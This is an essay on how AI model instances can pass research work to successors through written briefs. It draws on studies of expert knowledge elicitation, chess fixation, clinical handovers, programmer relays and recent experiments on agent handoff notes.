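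Dunbar found that scientists often couldn't remember the steps that had led them to an idea. They used 99 analogies in 16 meetings, but when he interviewed them afterwards, they rarely remembered the analogies. All but two came from biology. When researchers compared their work with something in the same organism, they usually drew on a specific case, most often an earlier experiment in their own laboratory.

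So a researcher who writes a brief from memory at the end of a project will probably leave out much of how she reached her conclusions. An AI instance's trace preserves whatever reasoning it wrote down as it worked. Dunbar's findings on analogies also suggest keeping plain descriptions of old experiments, including failed ones, because a later researcher may see a likeness that nobody could have predicted when the experiment ended.

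### When a familiar solution hides a better one

Experience can also stop people from seeing a simpler solution. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes a 1942 experiment in which Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out amounts of water with three jugs. In one problem the jugs hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jug, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems that could be solved the same way, Luchins gave people one that looked similar but needed a simpler method. Many said it was impossible, although people who hadn't seen the earlier problems solved it quickly. Psychologists call this fixation on a familiar method the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental attitude.

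Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, tested whether the Einstellung effect also occurs in experts. They showed strong chess players a position and asked for the quickest way to win. All the players soon saw a famous five-move checkmate, but there was also a less familiar three-move one. The experimenters then moved one piece so that the famous checkmate no longer worked, and showed the new position to the players who had missed the shorter solution. Weaker players saw only this changed position.

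| Players | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the shorter win with the famous one available | Found it with the famous one removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

When the famous checkmate was available, each of the stronger groups performed about as well as players three standard deviations below them did when it was not. The best players were the least affected, but half of them still missed the shorter win.

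Eye tracking suggested why. The players said they were looking for a shorter solution, but their eyes kept returning, without their being aware of it, to the squares involved in the famous checkmate.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, partly confirmed the result with 17 experts and 17 novices. When the familiar move was good but not the best, eight experts and eight novices chose it. When it was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their eyes gradually moved away from it. A familiar idea therefore seems to do the most harm when it works fairly well, but this comparison is tentative because the familiar move was good in only one of the four test positions.

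These experiments are about people, and a language model may not become fixated in the same way. If it does, a brief could cause the fixation by telling the successor which approach to think of first. In another of the chess experiments, players who went straight to the changed position found the three-move win in 37 seconds on average. Those who had first seen the version with the famous checkmate took 78 seconds, even though they already knew most of the position. A successor that has read about its predecessor's method in detail might likewise be slower to find a better one than an instance that has read nothing.

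Sheridan and Reingold's results suggest that a method recorded as a moderate success is more likely to have this effect than one recorded as a failure. The riskiest line in the researcher's brief may be the one reporting that her best setting catches 84% of the lies, because it gives the successor a good reason to keep adjusting that setting.

A lead marked "dead" poses a different risk. The predecessor may have missed a way to make it work because she was fixated on one version, and the label discourages others from looking again. If the invented researcher saw everything she tried in her three weeks on averaging as a kind of average, she may never have considered another way to combine the layers. Her colleague's rewritten program doesn't rule this out, because it repeated the same idea.

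Every strong player found the better solution once the chess position was changed to remove the familiar one. This suggests a remedy: a laboratory could give one successor the full brief and another only the data and the research question, with no mention of averaging. The second instance will waste some time on things the researcher already knows. But if it also suggests a way of combining layers that isn't on her list, the lead may deserve another try.

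## Experiments on how much people pass on in words

A laboratory can give a successor instance a full brief only if the predecessor has managed to write one. Experts often leave out much of what they do when they explain it, usually without noticing. Some experiments have measured how much they leave out, and others have tested whether questions or a standard form can recover it. Most involve surgeons, doctors and programmers.

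### What surgeons leave out when they teach

In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), Maura Sullivan and colleagues filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation to open an airway through the front of the neck. They compared what the experts said with a list of 46 steps.

| Kind of step | Number on the list | Left out, on average |
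| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The experts often said what to do without saying how. They explained how to carry out only 13% of the actions.

Sullivan's group then tried elicitation, which means drawing out an expert's knowledge with structured questions. They used cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding out what experts notice, know and decide while they work. Each interview began with a free description of the operation, in which the experts mentioned 44% of the steps on average, only slightly more than the roughly 40% they had mentioned while teaching. The figure rose to 66% once the interviewer started asking structured questions. Some of that gain may have come from the extra time, because the questions always followed the free description.

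With only three surgeons, the exact percentages are unreliable. The list of steps may also be incomplete, because it too came from surgeons, including three more interviewed in the same way, and it leaves out any step that none of them could put into words. The 66% is therefore a share of what surgeons can collectively describe, and the share of what they know may be lower. However, some of the apparent omissions may be steps that a particular surgeon does differently or considers unimportant.

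A good teacher might also leave things out on purpose, to avoid overloading a beginner. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues tried to rule this out in an earlier study of colonoscopy (examination of the bowel with a flexible camera), *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008). They told three surgeons, all with reputations as outstanding teachers, to think aloud and be as thorough as possible, and afterwards asked them what they might have missed. The surgeons still mentioned only 46% to 61% of the steps, explained how to do 26% to 50% of them, and described 25% to 43% of the decisions.

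Sullivan and colleagues explain this by saying that practice makes a skill automatic, so experts lose conscious access to its steps. But they built their checklist from later interviews with the same three surgeons, so at least one of them could describe each step when asked. Much of what was missing seems to have been knowledge that the surgeons could express but didn't think of. If so, a brief could include it.

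The checklist also shows what an interview may fail to bring out. One of its decisions reads "Determine how much you can push without causing harm." A beginner who reads this learns that pushing too hard is dangerous, but not how hard is too hard. "Decide which false alarms deserve a closer look" would have the same defect in a research brief. Interviewers who count the decisions an expert has named may overestimate how much of her judgment they have recorded.

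Elicitation also takes a lot of work. The colonoscopy analysis took about 30 hours, and Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours for each hour of expertise. At 30 hours each, sixty handovers would take 1,800 hours, or most of a year's work for one person. If it had the right questions, an AI instance could do the interviewing with much less human work.

### Asking about one incident

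In 1988, Gary Klein, who had studied how fire commanders make decisions, developed an interview method with Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco. According to Klein's *Critical Decision Method*, the interviewer starts from a real, unusual event that called for an expert's decision. The interviewer then goes over the event several times.

1. The expert tells the story from beginning to end.
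2. The interviewer and the expert put the events in order and mark the points where she made a decision or came to see the situation differently.
3. At each of these points, the interviewer asks what she noticed, what it reminded her of, what she expected to happen and what else she considered doing.
4. The interviewer changes the story. What would she have done if one of the signs had been missing? What mistake might a less experienced person have made?

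If the interviewer asked an expert how she judges anomalies, she would have to come up with a theory about herself, which might be wrong. It is easier for her to remember what she saw on a particular afternoon.

Suppose an interviewer asks the invented researcher about her fifth week, when she discovered that her program was counting refusals as honest answers. She says she noticed the refusals in the model's raw answers. The interviewer asks why she was reading those, and she replies that she always reads some before she looks at the average. The interviewer has now learned about the habit she would never have thought to put in a brief, without needing to suspect that she had it. Asking how she happened to notice something is useful after almost any discovery.

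Her three strange scores are harder. The interviewer could show her some ordinary false alarms and ask what would have to change for one of them to bother her as much. She might then be able to name what she was reacting to, or she might invent a plausible reason unrelated to her original reaction. The interview alone can't show which has happened. Dunbar's biologists, after all, soon forgot most of their analogies.

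An interviewer can check an AI instance's answers against its trace. But if the instance responded to some feature of an answer without mentioning it there, the interviewer has no more evidence than she would have with a person.

### Getting rules for expert systems

In the 1970s and 1980s, many AI researchers built expert systems, programs that reason from large collections of rules such as "if the patient has these symptoms, consider this disease". They had to get the rules from human experts, which Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the field, called the bottleneck in building such programs. Experts tended to give textbook rules that they didn't quite follow themselves, or to state a rule and remember its exceptions only later.

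Builders partly got around this by running an unfinished program on real cases and showing the expert its conclusions. A doctor who couldn't list all his exceptions in advance could often say what was wrong with a particular diagnosis, and the builder would turn his objection into another rule. Testing a draft brief on a fresh instance could help in the same way, because a specific wrong answer may prompt the writer to explain something that a general question would not.

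The process could go well when the subject was narrow. *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems* describes an informal experiment at Expertech in which 18 general practitioners spent a weekend recording how they diagnosed four routine but not trivial medical conditions. By the end, the doctors thought they could agree on draft rules once they concentrated on writing explicit ones. If the weekend lasted two days, each condition took nine days of a doctor's work. Any rules the doctors agreed on could still be inaccurate, since all 18 could share the same mistake.

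The commentary defines know-how as expertise that people acquire by doing a job, and claims that it determines the overwhelming majority of an experienced worker's decisions. Many of those decisions are presumably routine, and the invented researcher could probably write rules for some of them, such as choosing a training setting or checking whether a run has failed. The doctors' success is weaker evidence about her three strange scores, because a rule for a common disease summarizes many earlier patients, and she has seen nothing like these answers before.

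### Whether learners benefit

Getting an expert to describe more steps is useful only if the extra steps help the people who receive them. In *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, Edwards, Coombs and colleagues (2021) combined trials comparing training built on knowledge elicited from experts with conventional training. They found 12 studies with 327 participants but could include only five of the trials in their calculations.

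Surgical trainees who received the elicited material scored 1.36 standard deviations higher on tests of knowledge and 2.06 higher on technical performance than those who did not. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 2.06 means that the average trainee who received the material would outperform about 98% of those who did not. An effect this large warrants some suspicion, because the studies averaged only 27 participants and small trials are more likely to be published when their results are striking. The plausible range for the effect on technical performance was also wide, from 1.17 to 2.96.

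Learners may have benefited from better presentation as well as better content. In one trial, the group with elicited material used an interactive website while the other group read a technical manual. In *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, Feldon and Stowe tried to separate these effects by analysing the content of both kinds of instruction in another experiment. The extra detail elicited from the experts explained significantly more of the difference than its presentation did. This suggests that a writer with limited time should add specific information to the brief before improving its layout.

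Medical students didn't benefit in either of the two trials that tested the technical performance of students alone. Edwards and colleagues suggest that people need some experience of surgery before they can use such detailed advice. Ryle and Pavese would both have expected this. But the evidence is thin. Neither trial used material with a published account of how anyone had drawn the knowledge out of experts, so the students may simply have had worse material.

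An AI successor is probably more like a trainee than a student when it does routine machine learning work, but it may be like a student when it has to judge what is worth investigating. If so, a more detailed brief would help it most with the work it already does fairly well.

David Feldon has also applied the method to science teaching, which is closer to research than surgery is. In *Translating Expertise Into Effective Instruction* (2010), Feldon, Timmer and colleagues studied its effects on the quality of biology students' laboratory reports and on how many students stayed in the subject. A summary in the grant database Grantome describes a double-blind comparison in laboratory courses in genetics, molecular biology and cell biology. The project's hypothesis was that students give up science partly because their professors unknowingly leave out problem-solving steps. Even a large improvement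 in such a course would leave open how well the method works for research. The course's designers can check whether an expert's advice leads students to the right answer because they know what each experiment should show, while the invented researcher has no known answer for her three strange scores.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

An experiment by Ought, a nonprofit that studied whether people can solve hard problems in small pieces, came much closer to a chain of short-lived instances. In its Relay project, in late 2018, programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in ten-minute turns. Each player could read and edit a shared document of notes and a program. After each turn, somebody who hadn't seen the problem before took over. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website that checks answers automatically. A typical one is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least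 two positive whole numbers.

In the results that Ought reported, 98 people had signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems. They solved four.

This isn't strong evidence against working from notes. Each problem got an average of about seven turns, or 70 minutes, while one of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Some chains may have failed only because nobody took another turn. Ought didn't rigorously compare the chains with people working alone, and it points out that some of the players couldn't have solved these problems even with unlimited time.

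The players' difficulties are more informative than the number of solutions. One player later recalled opening a ten-page record of everything earlier players had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the whole turn. The same player made the most progress when the notes included a specific task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. He could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

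An AI instance can read ten pages in seconds, so it wouldn't lose its whole turn to reading. It would still benefit from a clear next step, but somebody first has to work out that the problem needs a fast test for primes, which takes more insight than writing the test. A successor that only carries out the next item on a list depends on its predecessor's judgment about what belongs there. The relay players could do useful work by following such a list, but it wouldn't have taught them to choose the next item themselves.

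The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one problem and failed. A mistake in a single line of the program survived until the last turn. Every player had the complete program, but they didn't know which parts they could trust, and ten minutes was too short to check everything. Ought notes that players generally couldn't be confident that a stranger before them hadn't introduced an error. A brief can help by stating which parts of a program somebody has tested and how. "The scoring program works" is much less useful than "I checked the scores of fifty answers by hand, but none of them were refusals."

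Players who wrote tests for parts of a problem gave their successors a quick way to check the work. Ought also found that it helped when players spent part of their turn simplifying the notes for the next person, or kept a list of tasks that separated those ready to start from those still too vague. Most people took several turns to stop trying to get as far as possible themselves and start leaving the problem in better shape for the next player. An instance that has only been rewarded for finishing tasks might need to learn the same thing.

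Ought ran another project, Mosaic, in which people broke reading-comprehension questions into smaller questions. Each person saw only one piece of the work, usually for 90 seconds. A question that one person could answer in five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours. Ought concluded that the short time limit made people frantic and might make the problem harder than necessary. It became more optimistic about limiting how much each person could read and write, for instance to 400 characters.

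That would also be a better model of a research brief, which has to be short enough for a human reviewer to read. An experiment that gave each person a day and limited the notes to five pages would be more informative about such a chain than one with ten-minute turns.

Notes can also explain too much. Psychologists have run experiments in which people took turns adjusting the weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster, each passing limited information to the next. Passing on a theory of why the wheel rolled faster could make the next person do worse, possibly because it led them to stop experimenting too early. Garg's advice to record the reason for every decision therefore calls for caution, since a mistaken reason may lead the reader to skip the experiments that would show it is wrong. If the invented researcher thinks that averaging failed because the layers make the same errors,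 but hasn't tested this, her brief should call it a guess.

### Handing over patients

Hospitals have much more experience with handovers than AI laboratories do, because doctors pass on their patients at every change of shift. The best-known attempt to improve this is I-PASS, a program whose name stands for the parts of a handover. *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents* lists them:

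- **Illness severity**, or how sick the patient is.
- **Patient summary.**
- **Action list**, or what the next doctor has to do.
- **Situation awareness and contingency planning**, which covers what might happen and how to respond.
- **Synthesis by the receiver**, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points in her own words and can ask questions.

Starmer and colleagues' *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) covers 10,740 admissions of children at nine hospitals that introduced the program for residents, doctors still training in a specialty.

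| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented, per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Minutes of spoken handover per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 |

The hospitals had about one fewer error for every 18 admissions, with almost no extra time spent talking. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. Doctors also became more likely to include each of the nine written and five spoken elements the researchers looked for.

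The Hospitalist (2015) points out that the study compared each hospital with itself at an earlier time, so it can't prove that the program caused the improvement. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, so the later patients probably weren't just healthier, but another safety campaign at the same time could have produced a similar pattern. The hospitals also introduced training, observation by senior doctors and a campaign to keep the program going, so these figures don't show how much of the benefit came from the form itself or from having the receiver repeat the main points.

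Better handovers don't always lead to measurably better results for patients. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 electronic handovers. Eighteen months after the program began, eight of the nine targeted elements had improved, but they found no significant difference in how often patients returned to hospital within 30 or 90 days. Patients return for many reasons, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit. Still, a laboratory that checks only whether each brief has all the required headings won't find out whether the next instance does better research.

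*I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* reports that later studies have found lasting improvements in a range of settings, but describes the program's value for more experienced doctors as an open question. Perhaps a standard form helps beginners most because it reminds them of what experienced doctors already include.

A patient is easier to hand over than a research project, mainly because doctors have looked after many similar patients and know what the next doctor is likely to need. They can use the same headings for a child with asthma and a child with a broken leg, and can prepare for common complications, for example by writing down which drug to give if a child's breathing gets worse. What a research successor needs depends on what it tries next, and the project's most important development may be one nobody expected.

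Mistakes in a clinical handover also tend to come to light sooner than mistakes in a brief. If the notes wrongly describe a patient as stable, the incoming doctor may notice as soon as she examines the patient, and a monitor may sound an alarm, whereas nothing happens to correct a brief that wrongly describes a lead as dead. The doctor who knows the patient best is also often back the next day, but an instance that has ended doesn't normally return. Research does have the advantage that a successor can repeat an experiment from the same starting point, which a doctor can't do with a patient.

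The section on contingencies is probably the most useful one to copy. The invented researcher can't explain why her three scores matter, but she may be able to say what would change her mind. She could write, "Retrain the classifier from a different random starting point. If the three answers no longer score above all the lies, drop them. If they still do, look for similar answers from another model." These instructions record some of her judgment about how long to persist, and a successor can follow them without sharing her feeling about the answers. But they cover only the outcomes she has thought of.

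### Questions from the person who takes over

In a clinical handover, the doctor taking over can ask questions, whereas the relay players mostly had to rely on what was written.

None of these studies directly compares a brief written alone with one that its future user drew out by asking questions. The interviews with surgeons come closest, but the interviewers were analysts who weren't going to perform the operation. Analysts and users probably discover different things. An analyst can follow a standard set of questions without knowing what is missing. A user can ask about exactly what she is about to do, but she may not realize she needs to ask about anything else. Letting her ask questions doesn't remove this problem, which is half of what Collins calls mismatched salience.

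The incoming researcher will often discover what to ask only after starting work, as the psychologists in the Dutch replication projects did. If she has to ask all her questions at the handover, she may be asking them too early. It would be better to let her read the brief, attempt a small part of the work and then talk to the person who wrote it.

People can arrange this by overlapping for a week. AI instances could overlap too, or a laboratory could save the predecessor's context window and load it into the same model whenever the successor has a question. The restored instance could answer questions that nobody had thought of at the time. In a chain of sixty, the last instance could question the first. The laboratory would have to keep the old model available for this, and human reviewers would have to read the answers as well as the brief, because an instance could also influence a later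 one through its answers.

The laboratory could add each answer to the brief so that later instances don't have to ask again. After many handovers, it would also have a record of the most common questions, and could turn them into headings that every writer has to fill in. This might produce a standard form that suits the laboratory's own research, even though no list of headings suits research in general.

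A successor's questions would draw out some of the invented researcher's knowledge. An instance that wanted to combine layers in a new way would read that averaging had failed and ask which combinations she had tried. But it would have no reason to ask whether she reads twenty raw answers before each average, because nothing in the brief or its plans would suggest the question.

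## Experiments in which AI agents take over from notes

Every new instance of an AI model sees a project for the first time, so researchers can stop a piece of work, give identical copies of it to several instances and vary only what each one reads. Ought couldn't do this with its relay of programmers, because a person can take over a given project for the first time only once. Its results therefore don't show how much the notes helped.

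### Taking over half-finished programs

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, ran such an experiment with programming agents. They used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in open-source programs, each of which would take a programmer between fifteen minutes and four hours. An agent solves a task if its repaired program passes hidden tests.

In the main experiment, the predecessor was always the model Qwen. The researchers stopped it at up to three points in each task:

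- after it first changed the program (75 cases)
- after it first saw a test result (75 cases)
- after its first change following a failed test (31 cases)

At each of these 181 points they froze the files and started four successors. All four got the original task and the half-finished program, but they differed in what else they could read:

1. **Files only.** The successor got nothing more.
2. **Full trace.** It got the record of everything the predecessor had done and seen.
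3. **Free summary.** It got notes that a model had written from the trace in its own way.
4. **Structured notes.** It got notes under fixed headings. A program filled in facts such as the changed files and the latest test result. A model added the rest, including what was still uncertain, what might need undoing and what to do next.

The researchers repeated all this with Qwen itself, Google's Gemma and Mistral's Devstral as successors, for a total of 2,172 runs. They counted each successor's steps, meaning its actions and the results it got back.

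| | Files only | Full trace | Free summary | Structured notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, median steps | 99 | 41 | 53 | 55 |
| Gemma, median steps | 49 | 21 | 33 | 39 |
| Devstral, median steps | 175 | 73 | 123 | 125 |
| Qwen, tasks solved | 46.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemma, tasks solved | 42.5% | 49.2% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Devstral, tasks solved | 34.3% | 49.2% | 43.6% | 44.8% |

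Notes cut the median number of steps by 20% to 46%, and the full trace cut it by 57% to 59%. A successor with only the files had to repeat its predecessor's tests and work out why the predecessor had changed the files. KC and Budathoki call this extra work "handoff debt".

The successors also solved more tasks when they had something to read, but these gains were less certain. The trace produced a statistically significant gain with all three models, while notes did so only with Devstral. The gains from notes with Gemma and Qwen were one to five percentage points and could be due to chance.

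The percentages of tasks solved also overstate what successors achieved in every condition. In 61 of the 181 cases, the predecessor had already fixed the fault when the researchers stopped it, so the successor only had to avoid spoiling the work. In the 110 cases that only needed finishing, successors with just the files solved 14% to 24%, and those given the kind of reading that worked best for their model solved 24% to 28%. Most unfinished tasks stayed unsolved whatever the successor read, which isn't surprising, since the predecessor hadn't found the answer either and couldn't have put it in the notes.

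With about a thirtieth of the text, the notes saved between 36% and 79% as many steps as the trace did, depending on the model and the kind of notes. The successor's first prompt was about 10,000 characters long with notes and 87,000 with the trace. About 7,200 characters of each were the task and general instructions, so the notes took up less than 3,000 characters and the trace about 80,000. The notes were roughly a page long, which a human reviewer can read at every handover.

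### After a failed attempt

Notes and traces tended to help more when the predecessor had failed a test and changed something in response. At this point, Qwen solved 35.5% of the tasks with the files alone, 45.2% with either kind of notes and 48.4% with the trace. Devstral solved 19.4% with the files alone and twice as many with the trace or the free summary. When the researchers stopped the predecessor after its first change, Qwen did about equally well with and without notes.

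The difference makes sense, because a file shows a change but not the failed test that led to it. There were only 31 such cases, though, so Qwen's gain from notes was three tasks and Devstral's largest gain was six. Gemma solved two fewer tasks with the free summary than with the files alone.

Three tasks show how a brief can succeed or fail. In the first, only the successor with the full trace found the solution. In the second, only the successor with structured notes did. Its notes identified the fault and the relevant test, and included the predecessor's doubts about its own partial repair. In the third, the structured notes left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor using them failed, while the successors with the full trace and the free summary succeeded. Each successor tried each task only once, so luck may explain some of these results.

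### Same model and different models

Qwen seemed to gain the most from Qwen's notes. With them, it took 44% to 46% fewer steps, while Gemma and Devstral took only 20% to 33% fewer. This is consistent with the idea that an instance writes best for a reader with the same training.

KC and Budathoki then ran a second experiment in which each of the three models also served as predecessor. Devstral saved 21% to 23% of its steps with its own notes, 21% to 27% with Gemma's, and 29% to 30% with Qwen's. The three predecessors left their work in different states, so this isn't a clean comparison, but Devstral showed no sign of an advantage with its own notes. Perhaps that is because notes on such tasks consist largely of file names, test results and next steps, which mean the same to any model. A shared background might matter more for a sentence like "these don't look like mistakes".

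The experiment has other limits. Its three models are small and open, with 24 to 31 billion weights. A stronger model might need notes less, because it can work out more from the files, or it might use the notes better. Each task had one handover, after work that would take a person a few hours at most, and a hidden test determined whether the result was right. The successors mainly needed to know what their predecessor had done. None had to decide whether an odd result deserved attention or whether the project was worth continuing.

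### When each instance rewrites the notes

In a chain of sixty instances, each successor also revises the brief before passing it on. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that such revision can go badly wrong. The paper studies a method in which a model rewrites all its notes after every task. The tasks came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated everyday applications such as email.

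After sixty rounds, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the model's accuracy was 66.7%. In the next round, the model rewrote them as 122 tokens, and its accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored with no notes. The researchers call this "context collapse".

This example shows that a single careless rewrite can destroy nearly all the knowledge in a brief. The loss need not be steady, as it was in the earlier calculation with a 95% chance of surviving each handover. One striking example doesn't show how often such collapses happen, but a laboratory could guard against this particular failure by having a program raise an alarm whenever a brief suddenly shrinks.

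Slower losses are harder to catch. Zhang and colleagues also describe "brevity bias", the tendency of instructions to become short and general as they are repeatedly revised. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, the instructions for writing software tests kept turning into versions of "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". That advice is sound, but a capable model doesn't need it. The invented researcher's discovery that the lies in her role-play data were twice as long as the honest answers might similarly become "check the training data for misleading patterns", which her successor would already have known to do.

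As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues keep the notes as a list of separate items, each with an ID number and a count of how often it has helped or misled. After a task, the model proposes new items or corrections, and an ordinary program adds them to the list. A later step removes duplicates. No model rewrites the whole list, so an item survives word for word unless there is a reason to change it. The researchers report average gains of 10.6% over strong alternatives on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial tasks.

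The list gets long, which the researchers consider an advantage because they think models work better from long, detailed notes and can pick out the relevant parts themselves. A human reviewer can't read the whole list at each handover, but she could read just the items that have changed since the last one. The counts are harder to apply to research. In AppWorld, feedback soon shows whether a model's program worked, but months might pass without any evidence for or against the advice to ignore false alarms about dates.

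### Keeping a scientist's doubts

Rewriting can also change how certain a statement sounds. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Notes2Skills*, studied what happens when AI agents work from laboratory notebooks, where firm observations, doubtful interpretations and ideas for next time often appear side by side. They distinguish two errors:

- **Uncertainty laundering** turns a doubt into a decision. The scientist writes that she isn't sure a reading is reliable, and the agent throws the reading away.
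- **Directive loss** turns a decision into an opinion. She writes that part of a recording is invalid and must be cut, and the agent keeps it.

The system picks out the statements that should affect later work and labels each one as a fact, a judgment or a suggestion. "Fact" means only that the author stated it without hedging. Every statement keeps its label and a link to the original passage.

The test used 48 recordings from three sessions with a nanopore, a tiny hole carrying an electric current that changes as molecules pass through. An agent had to choose whether to keep each recording, mark it for review, change how events in it are detected, cut it short or discard it. The table shows the agent's agreement with experts on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

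| What the agent worked with | Session 1 (17 recordings, many doubtful notes) | Session 2 (22 recordings) | Session 3 (9 recordings, mostly firm notes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The scientist's own notes | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Labelled statements that people had checked | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| The same, plus a program that checks each decision | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| The same program, with statements that a model picked out and labelled | 0.51 | −0.07 | −0.03 |

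In the second row, surprisingly, the agent agreed with the experts only slightly more than chance would predict in all three sessions, even though it could see exactly how sure the scientist had been. Agreement improved greatly once a program blocked drastic actions, such as discarding a recording, unless both the notes and the recording supported them. The researchers also told the agent to be more cautious in that condition, so the program may not account for all of the improvement.

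In the last row, a model had to find the relevant statements itself. In the second and third sessions, more than half of the statements it picked were not instructions, and the system preserved these mistakes. Three sessions are too few for general conclusions, and in the third, a simpler version of the system scored 0.80, higher than the full version.

The invented researcher would say that the false alarms about dates look "like the sort of thing that goes away with more data". After a few rewrites this could become "false alarms about dates go away with more data", and by the sixtieth instance nobody would know that it had started as a guess. A label such as "untested" would keep that fact in the brief, but the nanopore results suggest that the successor may still ignore the label. The laboratory might need a rule that a program can enforce, for example that no instance may remove answers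 from the test set because of an untested statement.

### Gaps that the successor doesn't notice

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, studied programming agents that didn't know what to ask. The tasks came from specialized software projects with conventions that nobody had written down. An agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 19.1% of the tasks. When the researchers gave it the source code of every function it needed, its success rate rose by about four percentage points. Adding summaries of how those functions worked, which an agent wrote after exploring the project, raised it by about one more point.

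In one failed task, the agent had to set up a search system that converts documents and users' questions into numbers and compares them. Another part of the project put each question into a standard template before converting it, so the documents had to go into the same template. No comment or documentation mentioned this. The agent's program ran without errors but failed every test because it broke this convention and one other. The agent's trace contained no sign that it had suspected either.

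This is the listener's half of mismatched salience, and the researchers deal with it in four steps:

1. They remove a function from the project and ask an agent to write it again from a description.
2. A program runs the new function and the original on the same inputs and shows the agent where the results differ. The agent can revise its work up to three times.
3. The agent writes down what it has learned. Each lesson states when it applies, what the rule is, what the evidence was and how reliable it seems.
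4. The system attaches each lesson to the relevant parts of the program. When a later agent opens or edits one of them, the lesson appears automatically.

With this method the agent solved 32.1% of the tasks, compared with 27.5% for the best competing agent. The rate fell to 27.5% when the researchers drew the lessons directly from the source code instead of from practice, and to 28.2% when later agents got lessons through a search instead of automatically. The method also raised the rate for GPT-5.5, a stronger model, from 16.0% to 42.8%.

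Jiang and colleagues call the missing knowledge tacit, but an agent that had run into the problem could explain it in a few sentences, so it is closer to what Collins calls relational knowledge. The experiment partly supports both sides of the philosophical dispute. Practice revealed rules that reading had missed, as Ryle might have expected. But later instances benefited from the written lessons without doing the exercises, which Polanyi's argument gives little reason to expect.

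The exercises require an original function to compare with. Unfinished research has no equivalent, but problems already solved along the way can serve the same purpose. The invented researcher could give a fresh instance her data from the fifth week, when her program was counting refusals as honest answers, and see whether it notices the error. If it doesn't, the brief needs a warning about that error.

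Automatic delivery would also suit her habit of reading twenty raw answers before looking at each average. She could change the scoring program to show twenty answers first, so that her successor would see them whether or not it knew that reading them was useful.

### Notes that make things worse

Some notes make an agent perform worse than it would with none. Jiang and colleagues also tested SWE-Exp, a method that collects lessons from earlier programming tasks and supplies those that seem relevant to a new one. The agent solved 7.8% of the tasks with these lessons, compared with 19.1% for the same kind of agent without them. They suspect that the lessons were too general and that nothing filtered out the bad ones. However, SWE-Exp competes with their own method, and its designers built it to repair reported faults, not to write new functions. In AppWorld, the model also did better with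 no notes than with the 122 tokens left after the collapse.

KC and Budathoki examined individual runs to find out why successors with notes had failed. Some notes told the general story correctly but left out a warning or the exact command for a test. Some successors trusted their predecessor's interpretation too much and continued in an unproductive direction, even though they all had instructions to treat earlier notes as historical evidence and check important claims against the files. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. Gemma solved only one or two fewer unfinished tasks out of 110 with notes than without.

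None of these experiments involved planting a false statement in otherwise good notes, so they don't show how easily one wrong sentence misleads a successor. A laboratory could easily test this by taking a brief that works, making one sentence false, and giving each version to a hundred fresh instances. It could count how many check the sentence and measure how much time the others lose.

The effect of a false sentence in a brief probably depends on the kind of claim it makes. If the brief wrongly reports that a test passed, the successor can rerun the test in a minute, but a wrong explanation of why averaging failed could take days to check.

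### What an instance can judge before it reads a brief

A successor with good judgment depends less on its predecessor's judgment. Researchers have measured one kind of judgment by asking models to predict how well an idea will work before anyone tries it.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of two competing ideas from conference papers had scored better. The leading models of the time did about as well as chance. GPT-4.1, for example, got 51.9% right. After the researchers trained it further on 6,000 older pairs with known results, it got 77% right on newer ones. They counted an answer as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places, so the scores may slightly understate how well the untrained models could predict results.

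People found the task hard too. On 45 pairs from research on language, the trained system chose correctly in 64.4% of cases. Groups of five researchers with experience in the topic, deciding by majority vote, were correct in 48.9%. The difference is seven pairs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The experts did no better than chance, even though each spent about nine minutes on a typical pair. But they were judging summaries of other people's ideas rather than problems they had worked on for months.

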